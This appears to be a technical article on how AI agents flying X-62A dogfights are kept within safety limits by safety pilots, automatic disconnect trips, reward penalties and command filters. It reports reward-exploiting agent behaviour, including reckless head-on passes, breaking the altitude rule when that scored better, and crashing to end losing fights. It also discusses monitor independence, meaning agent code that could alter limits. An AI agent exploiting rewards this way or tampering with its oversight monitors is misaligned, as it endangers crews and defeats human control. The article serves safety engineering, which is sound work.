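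The prediction assumes straight flight, but pilots in a dogfight turn constantly. In those 3.4 seconds a 5 g turn moves an aircraft about 900 feet to the side, so an F-16 that turned towards the X-62A could cut the miss from 1,200 feet to 300. A 9 g turn would move it about 1,500 feet. To guarantee 1,000 feet of separation against any turn the opponent might make, the team would have to require a predicted miss of about 2,500 feet, and the agent would never fly a close pass.

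A team that wants realistic head-on passes has to rely partly on how the opponent behaves. To make that behavior predictable, pilots keep right, start on offset paths and assume that the other aircraft has not seen them. A human F-16 pilot who follows these rules will not turn into the X-62A at the last moment. The agent has to follow them too, because the F-16 pilot will be counting on it to do so.

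Prediction also needs good data. An F-16 flying at 600 miles per hour moves 88 feet in a tenth of a second, so a position report that late is wrong by 88 feet, a significant part of a 500-foot margin. Such errors carry through to the monitor's predictions, but a pilot looking out of the window can check those predictions by eye.

Engineers have tried to put the calculation into software. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a test on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network. The network was meant to hold a steady course that pointed it at another aircraft, and a software monitor had to turn the X-62A out of the way. A limit calculated this way lets an agent fly close when the geometry is harmless and intervenes early when it is not. Its mathematical guarantee holds only as far as the model matches the real aircraft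 and opponent, and a network flying straight is a much easier case than a dogfight.

A simpler remedy for tail chases is to limit the closure rate according to range. According to Shield AI, pilots in early test flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied the closure rate to the distance from the target. Engineers built it into the agent's training, and precision and safety improved in later tests.

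Shield AI does not give the rule, but the physics suggests its form. An aircraft slowing at a steady rate a needs a distance d = v²/2a to lose a closure rate v. If the chasing aircraft can slow down at half a g and must not come within 1,000 feet, it can close at up to about 150 knots at 3,000 feet and about 75 knots at 1,500 feet. An agent that followed this curve would stop closing at 1,000 feet without anyone having to stop the fight, provided the defender held its speed. If the defender brakes hard, the attacker has to turn away, as human pilots do.

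### The height needed to recover from a dive

The altitude floor guards against starting a pull-out too late to avoid the ground. In a pull-out, the aircraft follows a curve whose radius is roughly V²/(g(n − 1)), where V is its speed and n the load factor. The 1 is subtracted because some of the lift supports the aircraft's weight. An aircraft diving at an angle γ below the horizon loses height equal to the radius multiplied by (1 − cos γ) during the curve.

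At 500 knots and 5 g, the radius of the pull-out is about 5,500 feet. The table also includes two seconds for someone to notice the dive, take control and begin to pull.

| Dive angle | Height lost before the pull | Height lost in the pull | Height left from a 10,000-foot floor | Height left from a 5,000-foot floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 850 feet | 750 feet | 8,400 feet | 3,400 feet |
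| 45 degrees | 1,200 feet | 1,600 feet | 7,200 feet | 2,200 feet |
| 60 degrees | 1,450 feet | 2,750 feet | 5,800 feet | 800 feet |
| 90 degrees | 1,700 feet | 5,500 feet | 2,800 feet | None: the aircraft hits the ground |

The radius is deliberately cautious, because gravity works fully against the turn only at the bottom of the curve. An exact calculation for the vertical dive at constant speed gives a loss of 4,900 feet instead of 5,500. But an aircraft pointing straight down tends to speed up, which the table ignores. Two seconds may also be too short if the safety pilot has to work out why the aircraft is diving, and each additional second in a vertical dive adds about 840 feet to the loss.

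A floor of 10,000 feet above the ground therefore allows the crew to recover from almost anything the agent could do at 500 knots. A 5,000-foot floor allows recovery from dives of up to about 60 degrees. That is enough for human pilots because they must also reduce any dive to 45 degrees or less before passing 5,000 feet. Below that, the steepest permitted dive in degrees is one percent of the height in feet, so 40 degrees at 4,000 feet and 30 degrees at 3,000. An agent with a 5,000-foot floor would need the same limits on dive angle for equal protection.

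Height lost in the pull rises with the square of speed, so whether a floor is high enough also depends on the speed limit. At 600 knots, the vertical dive with its two-second delay uses almost exactly 10,000 feet.

Shield AI doesn't say whether its 10,000-foot altitude is measured from sea level or from the ground, and the difference matters here. The airfield at Edwards is about 2,300 feet above sea level, so a floor of 10,000 feet above sea level would be about 7,700 feet above the airfield, and less above the surrounding hills. The vertical dive at 500 knots would then end with about 500 feet to spare, compared with 2,800 feet if the floor was measured from the ground. A test plan should state the reference for each altitude, and a reviewer who finds an altitude without one should ask for it.

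Software can replace the fixed floor with a predicted one, just as it can for separation. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls up at the last moment. The F-16 procedures warn that it leaves only a minimal buffer and forbid pilots from triggering it on purpose. A test team should likewise keep it as a last resort. If the agent regularly gets low enough to trigger it, the planned altitude limit above it is not working.

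### Speed and load factor

Too much load factor can bend or break the aircraft, and it drains blood from the pilots' heads until they lose consciousness. Under the F-16 procedures, a pilot who exceeds the limit must end the mission and land as soon as practical from a straight-in approach, even if the aircraft seems undamaged. If the agent exceeded the limit once on a test flight, the crew could not fly the remaining test points. Because of the risk of losing consciousness, pilots who plan to exceed 5 g first check that their bodies and equipment are ready by flying a g-awareness exercise with at least 6,000 feet between aircraft.

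The Air Force has not published a g limit for the ACE agents. Copp reports 5 g on Kendall's flight, but the team may have chosen gentler manoeuvres than usual because a senior official was in the front seat. Engineers added structural limits to the agents' simulations only before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The aircraft's safety trips also monitor about 200 limits, including load factor.

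Lowering the g limit quickly makes a dogfight test less useful because the aircraft turn more slowly. At 500 knots, an aircraft turns about 11 degrees per second at 5 g, 15 at 7 g and 20 at 9 g. Reversing direction takes 17 seconds at 5 g and 9 seconds at 9 g. An agent held to 5 g against an F-16 allowed 9 g would lose most turning fights, and the results would reveal little about its tactics. Holding both aircraft to the same low limit keeps the fight fair, but they turn more slowly and in wider circles than in a real dogfight.

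The agent's g limit should not apply to the escape manoeuvre, so that the safety pilot can pull harder in an emergency. A pull-out from a vertical dive at 500 knots loses about 7,400 feet of altitude at 4 g and 3,700 feet at 7 g. Limiting the agent leaves the crew some reserve, because the agent can never put the aircraft into a turn that already uses all the g available.

Low speed is a less obvious hazard. The maximum lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the airspeed. An aircraft that needs 130 knots to hold itself up at its maximum angle of attack cannot reach 5 g below about 290 knots, and the calculations above assume 5 g for every escape turn and pull-out. A slow aircraft is also closer to losing control, as well as less able to get out of the opponent's way.

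In all normal manoeuvring, F-16 pilots must act when the low-speed tone sounds. In practice combat below 5,000 feet, the minimum speed is 350 knots. Pilots of the two-seat F-16D, the model from which the X-62A came, must avoid abrupt or full control movements below 150 knots during air combat training.

Some manoeuvres are banned at any speed, including the negative-g jink, in which a pilot pushes the nose down abruptly to spoil an attacker's aim. Pilots also may not trick the flight-control limiters to gain performance. A human pilot can follow a written ban, but a reinforcement-learning agent will use any manoeuvre that improves its score, so engineers have to turn every ban into a penalty in training, a restriction on the agent's commands or a condition that disconnects it. The control software in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) corrected commands to keep the X-62A within g and altitude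 limits in flight in September 2024.

### What wide margins cost

Wide margins are usually right early in a programme, and easy to justify in a safety review, because the agent is new, the simulator may be wrong and nobody yet knows how quickly the safety pilots will react. But each margin also rules out some of the flying a dogfight involves.

A pass at 2,000 feet gives both aircraft room to start turning before they meet. A 7 g turn at 500 knots is about 6,400 feet across, so the offset is almost a third of the turn's diameter. A real opponent might fly straight at the agent to deny it that room, and an agent that has only flown wide passes will not have faced this in the air. A 1,000-foot minimum also makes the agent break off a gun attack earlier than a human pilot would under the ordinary 500-foot rule.

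A high floor moves the fight into thinner air. Air at 20,000 feet is about 28 percent less dense than at 10,000, so the wings produce that much less lift at the same true airspeed and angle of attack, and the engine gives less thrust. Good results at high altitude may not carry over below the floor, where the aircraft responds differently and the agent also has to avoid the ground.

When a limit is close to where the fight naturally goes, ordinary variation keeps breaking it, and each breach ends a test point that the crew has to fly again. Limits that rely on predictions also cause false alarms, because a prediction made several seconds before a pass will often show a near miss that one normal turn would avoid. Safety pilots who take over for too many false alarms may start to wait and see, and then respond too late to a real danger.

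Engineers can avoid some of this by training the agent to stricter limits than the crew enforces. In a 45-degree dive at 500 knots, the agent needs 1,600 feet to pull out at 5 g, so it must start by 11,600 feet to stay above a 10,000-foot floor. If the penalty in simulation begins exactly at 10,000 feet, the agent may learn to level off just above it, and any small difference between the simulator and the real aircraft will cause a knock-it-off. A simulated floor of 11,000 feet leaves the agent less room to fight but gives the crew 1,000 feet in which to notice a problem.

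## Disconnecting the AI: the safety pilot and the automatic safety trips

Limits on separation, altitude and g protect a crew only if the agent is disconnected in time. On the X-62A, the safety pilot could disconnect it by hand, and a monitor could do so automatically. Either way, the jet went back to flying as an ordinary F-16, because it has two flight control systems and the agent used only one.

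### Two control systems in one aircraft

An F-16 needs a computer to fly. Its designers gave up natural stability for agility, so the aircraft does not return to steady flight on its own after a disturbance, and the flight control computer has to correct it continuously. The Air Force test pilot Gregory Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that a pilot's stick movements are requests to that computer.

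The X-62A still has that computer, along with a second flight control system, the VISTA Simulation System, which the crew switch on only in flight. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) describes an early version that ran in parallel with the normal F-16 control laws, the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. It could move the horizontal tail, ailerons, rudder and flaps and set the engine's thrust almost without restriction. The upgraded version also runs alongside the original computer, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022).

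The upgrade added more software on top. I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* credits the simulation system to Calspan and two further layers to Lockheed Martin. From the top down, the arrangement during the ACE flights was roughly this:

| Layer | What it does | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses stick, rudder and throttle positions | Almost daily during the test windows |
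| System for Autonomous Control of Simulation | Hosts the agent, sends it flight data and passes its commands down | New in the upgrade |
| Model Following Algorithm | Makes the X-62A move as the imitated aircraft would | New in the upgrade |
| VISTA Simulation System | Moves the control surfaces and sets the thrust | Replaced in the upgrade |
| Safety trips | Switch off everything above when a limit is near | Proven in the late 1990s, then left alone |
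| F-16 flight controls | Fly the aircraft when the upper layers are off | Kept from the original aircraft |

The test system gave the agent the opponent's position and motion directly, as a set of fewer than 100 numbers by Search's estimate, so it needed no radar or camera. The agent output positions for the stick, rudder and throttle. Those commands went to a computer model of an ordinary F-16, and the lower layers made the real aircraft follow the model.

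Having an F-16 imitate an F-16 is useful because individual jets differ slightly from the rest of the fleet. Chris Cotting, the Test Pilot School's director of research, told Breaking Defense that the simulated version removes those differences from the results (*Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out*, 2023).

Two people on the programme used the word "sandbox" for different parts of this design. Harris, the Lockheed Martin engineer, meant the space in which an agent sends its commands to a model. Cotting used "safety sandbox" for the limits that make the simulation system switch itself off when they are exceeded. The model alone does not protect the two people aboard, because if the agent puts the simulated F-16 into a steep dive, the X-62A dives too.

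### Who sits where

The safety pilot sits in the rear cockpit. When engineers built the aircraft, they moved all the controls and displays that the pilot in command needs there from the front cockpit, according to Calspan's fact sheet *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005). The front cockpit has sticks with adjustable feel, which normally control only the simulated aircraft. The rear cockpit's other equipment includes a repeater of the head-up display and automatic throttle tracking, according to FlightGlobal. The tracking presumably keeps the rear throttle lever matched to the engine, so that thrust does not jump when the safety pilot takes over.

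Hobbs and colleagues, whose hazard analysis covered a planned formation test on the same aircraft, put the safety pilot in the front seat and the engineer in the back. This looks like a mistake, because every description of actual flights puts the safety pilot in the back. The seat affects what the pilot can see, though. To help the safety pilot keep the leader in view, Hobbs and colleagues wanted the test aircraft to stay at or below the leader's altitude when the two were within 500 feet. For a pilot in the rear seat, the front seat and its occupant block part of the view straight ahead, which is where the F-16 appears in a head-on pass. The repeater may make up for some of the lost view.

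In late 2022 only three people were qualified for the rear seat, all of them F-16 instructor pilots with special training on the aircraft. Anyone who could pass a flight physical could sit in front. The person in front was usually a flight engineer who ran the simulation systems or, on the AI flights, someone overseeing the agent. Defense News described the crew for the later dogfights as two pilots.

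In Cotting's account of a typical flight, the safety pilot first brings the aircraft to the right altitude and speed. The person in front loads the aircraft to be imitated, and the safety pilot engages the simulation. The person in front then picks an agent on a tablet and loads it, and a button in the cockpit hands control to the agent. Hobbs and colleagues divided the work similarly for a formation test. The safety pilot would fly between test points and guard the aircraft during them, while the engineer started and stopped the network. Staff in a ground control room would choose the test points and could also end the test.

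Either person on board may be able to switch the experimental system off. *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Kivioja, Larson and colleagues, 1996), a report for the Test Pilot School, describes this rule in the first test project to use the aircraft, in 1995. Accounts of the AI flights mention only the safety pilot's switch. A plan that lets both people switch the system off should still make one of them responsible for doing so, since each may otherwise wait for the other.

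### What happens in a safety trip

The monitor behind the automatic trips checks the X-62A's own condition. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of what it may track:

- how far and how fast the elevator, ailerons and rudder move
- angle of attack and sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side)
- load factor, both vertical and sideways
- airspeed, roll angle and roll rate
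- limits on the strength of the control surfaces.

The 1995 trips also covered sensor and computer failures, and control movements that could make the structure vibrate. The monitor cannot enforce an angle-of-attack limit without a working angle-of-attack sensor, so if that sensor fails, the safe choice is to hand the aircraft to a human, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet.

Kivioja and colleagues counted over 100 automatic trips, and The Air Current reports over 200 limits on the present aircraft. Engineers may have added some between the two counts, or the two sources may differ in what they count as one limit.

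The limits lie inside the range that the F-16 itself can withstand, so the safety pilot has room to recover after one trips. The VISTA Integrity Monitor enforces them. Calspan's 2005 fact sheet describes it as quad-redundant, meaning that four channels do the same job. Systems of this type normally compare the channels' results so that the others can outvote a faulty one. Engineers therefore put the extra reliability into the equipment that disconnects the experiment, so the experiment itself did not need it.

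When the aircraft approaches a limit, the monitor switches off the simulation system, which also cuts off the agent's commands. The F-16's own flight controls take over, the aircraft steadies, and the safety pilot flies it.

Gray called the first moments after a trip, when things still seem to be going wrong, "disconcerting", and told The Air Current that a pilot almost has to take a breath. This is probably because disconnecting the agent stops its commands but leaves the aircraft banked, diving or turning. A pilot who reacts to that first impression may make a large correction to an aircraft that is already recovering.

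The 1995 tests left almost no time for such a pause. The pilots were judging how the aircraft handled on landing while it imitated ten sets of flight characteristics, some of them deliberately poor. The evaluation pilot approached 300 feet to one side of the runway and, at 300 feet above the ground, had to move across and touch down in a marked box. If the simulation tripped off, the safety pilot took control immediately. Either pilot could break off an approach that looked unsafe. Before anyone tried to land with the configurations predicted to handle worst, the team had them flown at about 10,000 feet.

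At 15,000 feet, a dogfight leaves the safety pilot enough height to take the breath Gray describes, but with another jet a few thousand feet away, the crew may have little more time than the landing crews had. Before each engagement, the safety pilot has to know whether a trip would leave time to wait or require an immediate response. If the AI disconnects while the X-62A is behind the F-16 and closing slowly, it makes sense to let the aircraft settle. If it disconnects just before a head-on pass, the pilot should already be turning away.

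A trip stops the experiment and leaves a person to fly the aircraft. No published description of a trip includes an escape manoeuvre, whereas the F-16's automatic ground collision system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

### Software that can change overnight

Flight-critical software normally goes through long verification and validation, in which engineers check that a program meets its specification and that the specification suits the job. According to Calspan's fact sheet, the X-62A's simulation system is not critical to flight safety, so it can be changed quickly "without extensive Verification and Validation". Bailey and Landers made the same point in 1998 and attributed it to the safety pilot's ability to take over at any time.

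The design had been serving student test pilots for years, and it suited machine learning even better, because a retrained network is in effect a new program. Cotting told Breaking Defense that he could fly twice a day and that the aircraft served as its own ground simulator, so the team could try a change on the ground in the aircraft that would fly it. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, an official on its programme credited the safety trips in particular, saying that the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours without running into airworthiness problems.

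This freedom covers only the software above the trips. After engineers replaced the simulation system in 2022, they had to flight-test the aircraft to show that the F-16's own controls still worked. Cotting described the early flights as "proving that none of that broke". The new system first flew on 20 September, more than eleven weeks before any agent used it. The team then tested how well the system could imitate an MQ-20 drone, a Learjet and an F-16.

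The layers must also be independent of each other. If an agent's program could slow down the monitor, change its limits or corrupt the data it reads, every new agent would have to be verified. Cotting said that the two upper systems are "completely independent of the flight control system". A reviewer of a similar test should ask for evidence of this, including which sensors, power supplies and data connections the layers share. In Hobbs and colleagues' design, a safety pilot's request for control goes through the same monitor that runs the automatic trips, and a single selector then switches between computer and pilot. To guard against a fault there, they suggest two to four separate paths for the pilot's commands.

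The automatic trips work the same way with every version of the agent, but frequent changes make the safety pilot's job harder. The pilot learns from experience how an agent tends to fly, and some of that knowledge goes out of date each time engineers load a new version. It makes sense for the crew to fly a new version first in a setup with plenty of room, even if the change looks small.

### Whether anything automatic watched the other jet

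The trips would have been far more useful in a dogfight if they had also disconnected an agent that came too close to the F-16. The War Zone reports a similar function, saying the safety trips were part of the AI agents and included code to define the allowed flight envelope, help avoid collisions in the air and with the ground, and control the use of weapons.

Most of the evidence suggests that the trips did not enforce a minimum distance from other aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, writing a few months before the first AI flights, the trips did not track other aircraft, and the safety pilot had been responsible for avoiding collisions on the Have Raider flights. Calspan and Gray both say that the 2022 upgrade did not change the safety system, so it would not have added a separation limit.

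Later research also treats automatic avoidance of nearby aircraft as an unsolved problem on the X-62A. The method in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* was shown to work only in simulation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, which reports flight tests of a different automatic limiter on the real aircraft in September 2024, still lists avoiding nearby aircraft as future work.

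The War Zone's article probably uses one name for both the aircraft's safety trips and limits set in the agent's software or training, which may explain the confusion. The article mentions weapons, but by 1995 the aircraft had lost its gun and its ability to fire medium-range radar-guided missiles. A weapons rule in the ACE tests would therefore most likely concern simulated shots, and such a rule belongs in the agent's software or training. Shield AI's list supports this reading because it gives the 1,000-foot minimum separation as a reason for people to call a knock-it-off.

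The ACE team may have had an automatic separation check in the upper software, where the data were available because the agents received the opponent's position directly. But no description of such a check has been published, and none of the known trips would have stopped the X-62A from flying towards the F-16 in an ordinary 4 g turn. The safer conclusion is that the two crews were the main protection against a collision in September 2023, together with the agents' training and the rules of the engagement.

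A separation trip could still have been useful in a tail chase, though it could not replace the safety pilot in a head-on pass, where a fixed distance gives too little warning. Its data should come from a different source than the agent's. That was difficult in 2023, when the agents had no sensors of their own for finding the opponent. In the X-62A's 2026 intercepts, an infrared pod supplied live data to the agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*. A monitor on such a flight could use the other aircraft's reported position as an independent check.

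### A handover close to another aircraft

A trip can create a collision hazard as well as remove one. Suppose the X-62A is in a 7 g turn at 500 knots, with the F-16 on the outside of the turn. The AI agent exceeds an angle-of-attack limit, and the monitor disconnects it. With nobody pulling on the stick, the X-62A's underlying F-16 controls hold roughly 1 g, so the aircraft flies almost straight. After two seconds it is about 400 feet outside the path the other pilot expected, which uses up most of the ordinary 500-foot separation.

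The F-16 pilot has no direct way to know that control of the X-62A has passed from the AI to the safety pilot, and may mistake a trip for a deliberate change of tactics. The X-62A's crew could report the change by radio, but the safety pilot is busiest at that moment. One solution is to treat every disconnection as a knock-it-off and have the person in the front seat make the radio call, which leaves the safety pilot free to fly. Both crews should also agree beforehand which way each aircraft turns after a trip.

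The worst time for a trip is during a turn to avoid a collision. An agent that pulls hard to miss the F-16 may approach the g limit, and the monitor would then end the one manoeuvre keeping the aircraft apart. The monitor would be working as designed, since it has no data on the other jet. Hobbs and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring their collision-avoidance system to work within the trips' limits, so that it would not plan an escape the monitor would interrupt. For an agent without such a system, the test team can also reduce the risk by starting the aircraft farther apart, so that any avoiding turn is gentler.

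These dangers were absent in December 2022 because the opponents were simulated, so a handover could at worst spoil the engagement. The safety pilots could learn how trips felt in a hard turn before they flew near a second aircraft, where mistakes would be dangerous.

### Taking over too late or too early

A safety pilot who is distracted, or who has lost sight of the other aircraft, may take over too late. Hobbs and colleagues also describe soft safety constraints, which can be violated briefly without harm but become riskier to violate the longer the violation lasts. For example, crossing another jet's wake quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. No monitor enforces these constraints, so the safety pilot has to decide when a violation has lasted too long.

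It is harder to decide when to disconnect the AI in a dogfight than in formation flight. In formation, an aircraft normally stays within sight of the other and out of its wake, so any departure stands out. In a dogfight, the pilots repeatedly lose sight of each other's aircraft, and a fighter attacking from behind is often near the other's wake. Because there is no obvious moment to stop, the safety pilot needs a numerical limit, such as the maximum acceptable number of seconds without sight of the F-16.

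Trust in the trips can also delay the safety pilot in disconnecting the AI. Calspan's fact sheet describes the safety pilot as the protection and the monitor as the backup, whereas Gray gives the trips most of the credit for protecting the aircraft. Both descriptions can be true for angle of attack or load factor. But if the monitor was not watching the other jet, no trip would act on that hazard, even if the pilot half expects one to. The brief before each flight should therefore state for every hazard whether a trip covers it or only the crew does.

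The safety pilot also has little information about what the agent is about to do. The Have Leash design includes a display of the network's status or an explanation of its plan, but an agent that outputs only stick, rudder and throttle positions has no written plan to show. The pilot has to infer what it will do next from the aircraft's motion.

Hobbs and colleagues attribute early takeovers instead to unfamiliarity with the limits, which can lead a pilot to see a normal manoeuvre as dangerous. They recommend covering the limits in the briefing before every test. There are more than 200, too many for a pilot to track in flight, so the briefing has to concentrate on those that the planned manoeuvres are likely to approach.

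A test team should tell its safety pilots plainly that nobody will criticise them for stopping too soon. It should also schedule time to refly some engagements, or the pressure to finish will push the pilots to wait longer before stopping.

### Trips that end useful tests

Safety limits that leave ample room for recovery also stop some flying that would have been safe. The 1995 project started with 18 sets of flight characteristics and dropped six before the main tests because they either set off the safety trips in flight or did not match what the team had asked for. The report does not give separate counts for the two reasons.

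A dogfighting agent has more reason to fly close to the limits than a pilot on a landing approach. Each trip ends the engagement early, which also distorts the results. Trips are most likely in the hardest turns, so the completed engagements will contain too few of those turns. Readers need to know how many trips occurred and which limit caused each one, but the ACE team has not published either.

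A team cannot simply loosen a trip that fires too often. The limits are the part of the aircraft that has to be right, and changing one would bring back the verification work that the design avoids elsewhere. Gray described leaving them alone as "hugely important". Hobbs and colleagues left open how large a buffer an agent needs inside the limits to avoid ending its own tests. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* argues that such protection can stop an aircraft from doing its job at all when the job requires flying near the edge of the envelope. One stated purpose of the paper's g limiter on the X-62A was to prevent safety trips.

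## Keeping the AI inside the limits without disconnecting it

Every safety trip or knock-it-off ends a test point, so a team gets more data when the agent stays inside the limits. Engineers can train the agent until it rarely approaches a limit. They can also put a filter between the agent and the aircraft to correct dangerous commands and let the rest through. Public accounts of ACE mostly describe training. A filter flew on the X-62A a year after the dogfights, with a human pilot giving the commands.

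### The rules missing from the 2020 trials

DARPA acknowledges in a video that the agent that beat a human pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight Trials had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). The simulation gave it little incentive to learn them. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) describe the simulation in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. They built Lockheed Martin's agent, which finished second and beat a human pilot 5–0 in a separate match.

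In the AlphaDogfight Trials, organised at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, an aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away. Damage per second rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500. A fight ended after 300 seconds, or sooner if one aircraft had no health left or dropped below 1,000 feet, which counted as a loss. The scoring did not account for near misses, and a shot from the front counted as much as one from behind. The agents also had perfect information about the opponent's position, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who organised the contest, call unrealistic in *AlphaDogfight Trials*.

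Heron's agent won by using that freedom. It flew straight at its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed and then veered away, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, as the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported at the time. Ordinary practice rules would have forbidden this attack, because a pilot must stop a head-on gun run at 9,000 feet and the simulated gun only worked within 3,000. At a closure rate of 1,200 miles per hour, the distance between the aircraft shrinks from 3,000 feet to 500 in 1.4 seconds. An aircraft still firing at 500 feet is pointing within about 9 feet of the target's centre and is 0.3 seconds from a collision.

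The simulation's one safety rule, the 1,000-foot floor, did not stop one of the four finalists from crashing into the ground three times on the last day.

### Turning a rule into a reward

A rule affects what a reinforcement learning agent learns only if breaking it lowers the agent's total reward. Engineers can subtract reward for as long as the agent breaks the rule, or end the simulated fight at once so that the agent earns no more.

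Ending the training fight suits events that no aircraft survives. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) recommends it for crashes, because otherwise the agent also has to learn what to do after a crash. But an early ending only deters an agent that expects to gain points by continuing. If an opponent is behind it and it is losing points at every step, it can stop the losses by flying into the ground. Engineers can prevent this by adding a large one-off penalty for crashing.

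Pope and colleagues publish their penalties in full. All three networks that flew their aircraft lost points for flying low, by the formula −4·[1 − S(h, 1/20, 1300)], where h is the height in feet and S is a smooth step from 0 to 1 centred on 1,300 feet. The penalty per time step is close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and nearly 4 at 1,200. Because the step is centred 300 feet above the real floor, the agent starts losing points while it still has some room to pull up.

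The engineers also penalized one of the three networks for coming within about 800 feet of the opponent, but only from behind, to stop it from overshooting. (The printed formula has the distance term reversed and would penalize staying farther away than 800 feet, but the description makes the intention clear.) The other two networks had no such penalty and learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

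Later agents use the same methods for other limits. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), which includes real flight tests, the penalty for angle of attack starts at a warning value and rises steeply towards the limit. The agent is also penalized for fast rotation and abrupt command changes, and the training episode ends if it loses sight of its target for too long. The simulated agent in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) loses points for leaving its assigned airspace.

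After pilots found Shield AI's agent too aggressive in gun attacks, engineers added a closure-rate rule to its training, which is the best-documented case from the X-62A. Engineers and test pilots discussed each flight afterwards, including whether the pilots could anticipate the agent's actions.

Pope and colleagues' reward for closing in suggests how an agent becomes too aggressive, although their agent came from a company other than Shield AI. It rewarded the agent in proportion to its closure rate from behind. The reward shrank as the aircraft drew nearer, to about 6 percent of its full value at 1,500 feet, but it never became a penalty for closing too fast. Shield AI has not published how it wrote the new rule into training. The natural form is a penalty that grows with every knot above the permitted closure rate for that range.

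Nobody found this problem until people flew with the agent, even though it had already flown a huge number of simulated dogfights. A penalty can only cover behaviour that somebody has thought of, and when an agent practises against other agents, no human pilot is there to be alarmed by its flying.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

An agent will break a rule despite the penalty whenever doing so scores better overall. Lockheed's most aggressive network earned about 3.7 points per time step for holding its gun on a target 1,200 feet ahead. At a height of 1,200 feet it lost about 4 points for flying low, a net loss of about 0.3. It would have lost 0.7 points by flying at a safe height with the opponent 90 degrees off its nose. The network therefore scored better by staying low and shooting.

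Timing weakens the penalty further. Algorithms give later rewards less weight than immediate ones, and Lockheed's networks used a discount factor of 0.99 per step at 50 steps per second. A penalty five seconds ahead therefore kept only 8 percent of its value (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). A 5 g pull-out from a 45-degree dive at 500 knots takes about five seconds, so when the agent has to start pulling, the penalty for hitting the floor is still too far off to matter much. A separate network chose among the three ten times per second with the same discount per step, so for that network a penalty five seconds ahead kept about 60 percent of its value.

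Pope and colleagues ran 13 versions of their agent through 300 simulated fights each, against opponents that had also trained with the penalty for flying low. Their agent lost 30 of the 3,900 fights by going through the altitude floor, and the opponents lost 86 that way. Together these were 3 percent of fights, even though the simulator modelled the aircraft exactly as the agents had learned it. The version entered in the final never went through the floor in its 300 fights, but with a sample that size we can only be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent.

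An aircraft can still hit the ground when control switches between networks that have each been trained to avoid it, so Pope and colleagues gave the network that chooses among them its own penalty for flying low. They also found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were about a millionth, but at 50 commands per second they added up and turned some wins into losses. The engineers rounded the networks' inputs and outputs to remove these differences. A flight test therefore depends on how the agent behaves on the aircraft's own computer.

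Raising the penalty for breaking a limit makes breaches rarer. Heron's agent could have been adjusted to put more weight on its own safety, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. But a very high penalty can teach an agent to avoid the fight. DeMay and colleagues also warn that rewards written from expert knowledge often encourage unintended behaviour. They prefer a curriculum, in which the agent moves from easy tasks to hard ones and learns mostly from the final result. This does not solve the safety problem, because the agent only learns a rule if breaking it affects the final result.

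Shield AI said it aimed for "near-zero" safety violations, a realistic goal for training. Because the limits protect two people, the team needs a separate safeguard that works when training fails.

### Filters that correct the agent's commands

The ACE team may have had a filter that corrected an agent's commands in flight, which is a form of run-time assurance. Johns Hopkins APL built the software layer through which the agents fly the X-62A, and says it "implemented training rules and safety protocols" in that layer. Before Kendall's flight, the laboratory also monitored the rules in software to find problems. APL has not published whether the layer could correct an agent's commands or only recorded breaches and warned people about them.

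A filter has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. An aircraft at 10,050 feet in a 60-degree dive is still above a floor of 10,000 feet, but nothing the pilot does will keep it there. Hamilton and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy every limit from the safe set, a smaller group of states from which the aircraft can continue to satisfy them. The filter has to keep the aircraft inside the safe set.

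Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, but for an aircraft this is hard to do accurately without excluding a lot of usable space. Alternatively, they can choose a backup manoeuvre and have a computer repeatedly predict, during the flight, whether it would still work from the aircraft's current state. If it would, the aircraft is in the safe set.

Filters also differ in how they step in. A switching filter leaves the agent's commands unchanged until the last moment, then hands control to the backup, much as the F-16's automatic ground collision system does. Other filters make the smallest change needed to keep the agent's command safe, which takes more computation. Blending filters mix the agent's command with the backup's and give the backup more weight as the safety margin shrinks. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a blending filter called Guardrails.

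### How Guardrails works

Guardrails models the X-62A as a point that rolls, pulls g and moves through the air. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. The aircraft turns away from a boundary and stays at the same height, so one manoeuvre protects both a sideways limit and an altitude limit.

A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ. At 500 knots, a 60-degree bank takes 2 g and gives a radius of about 12,800 feet, while a 75-degree bank takes 3.9 g and gives about 5,900 feet. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary needs one turn radius to come parallel to it, so the backup has to start the turn more than a mile away even with the steeper bank.

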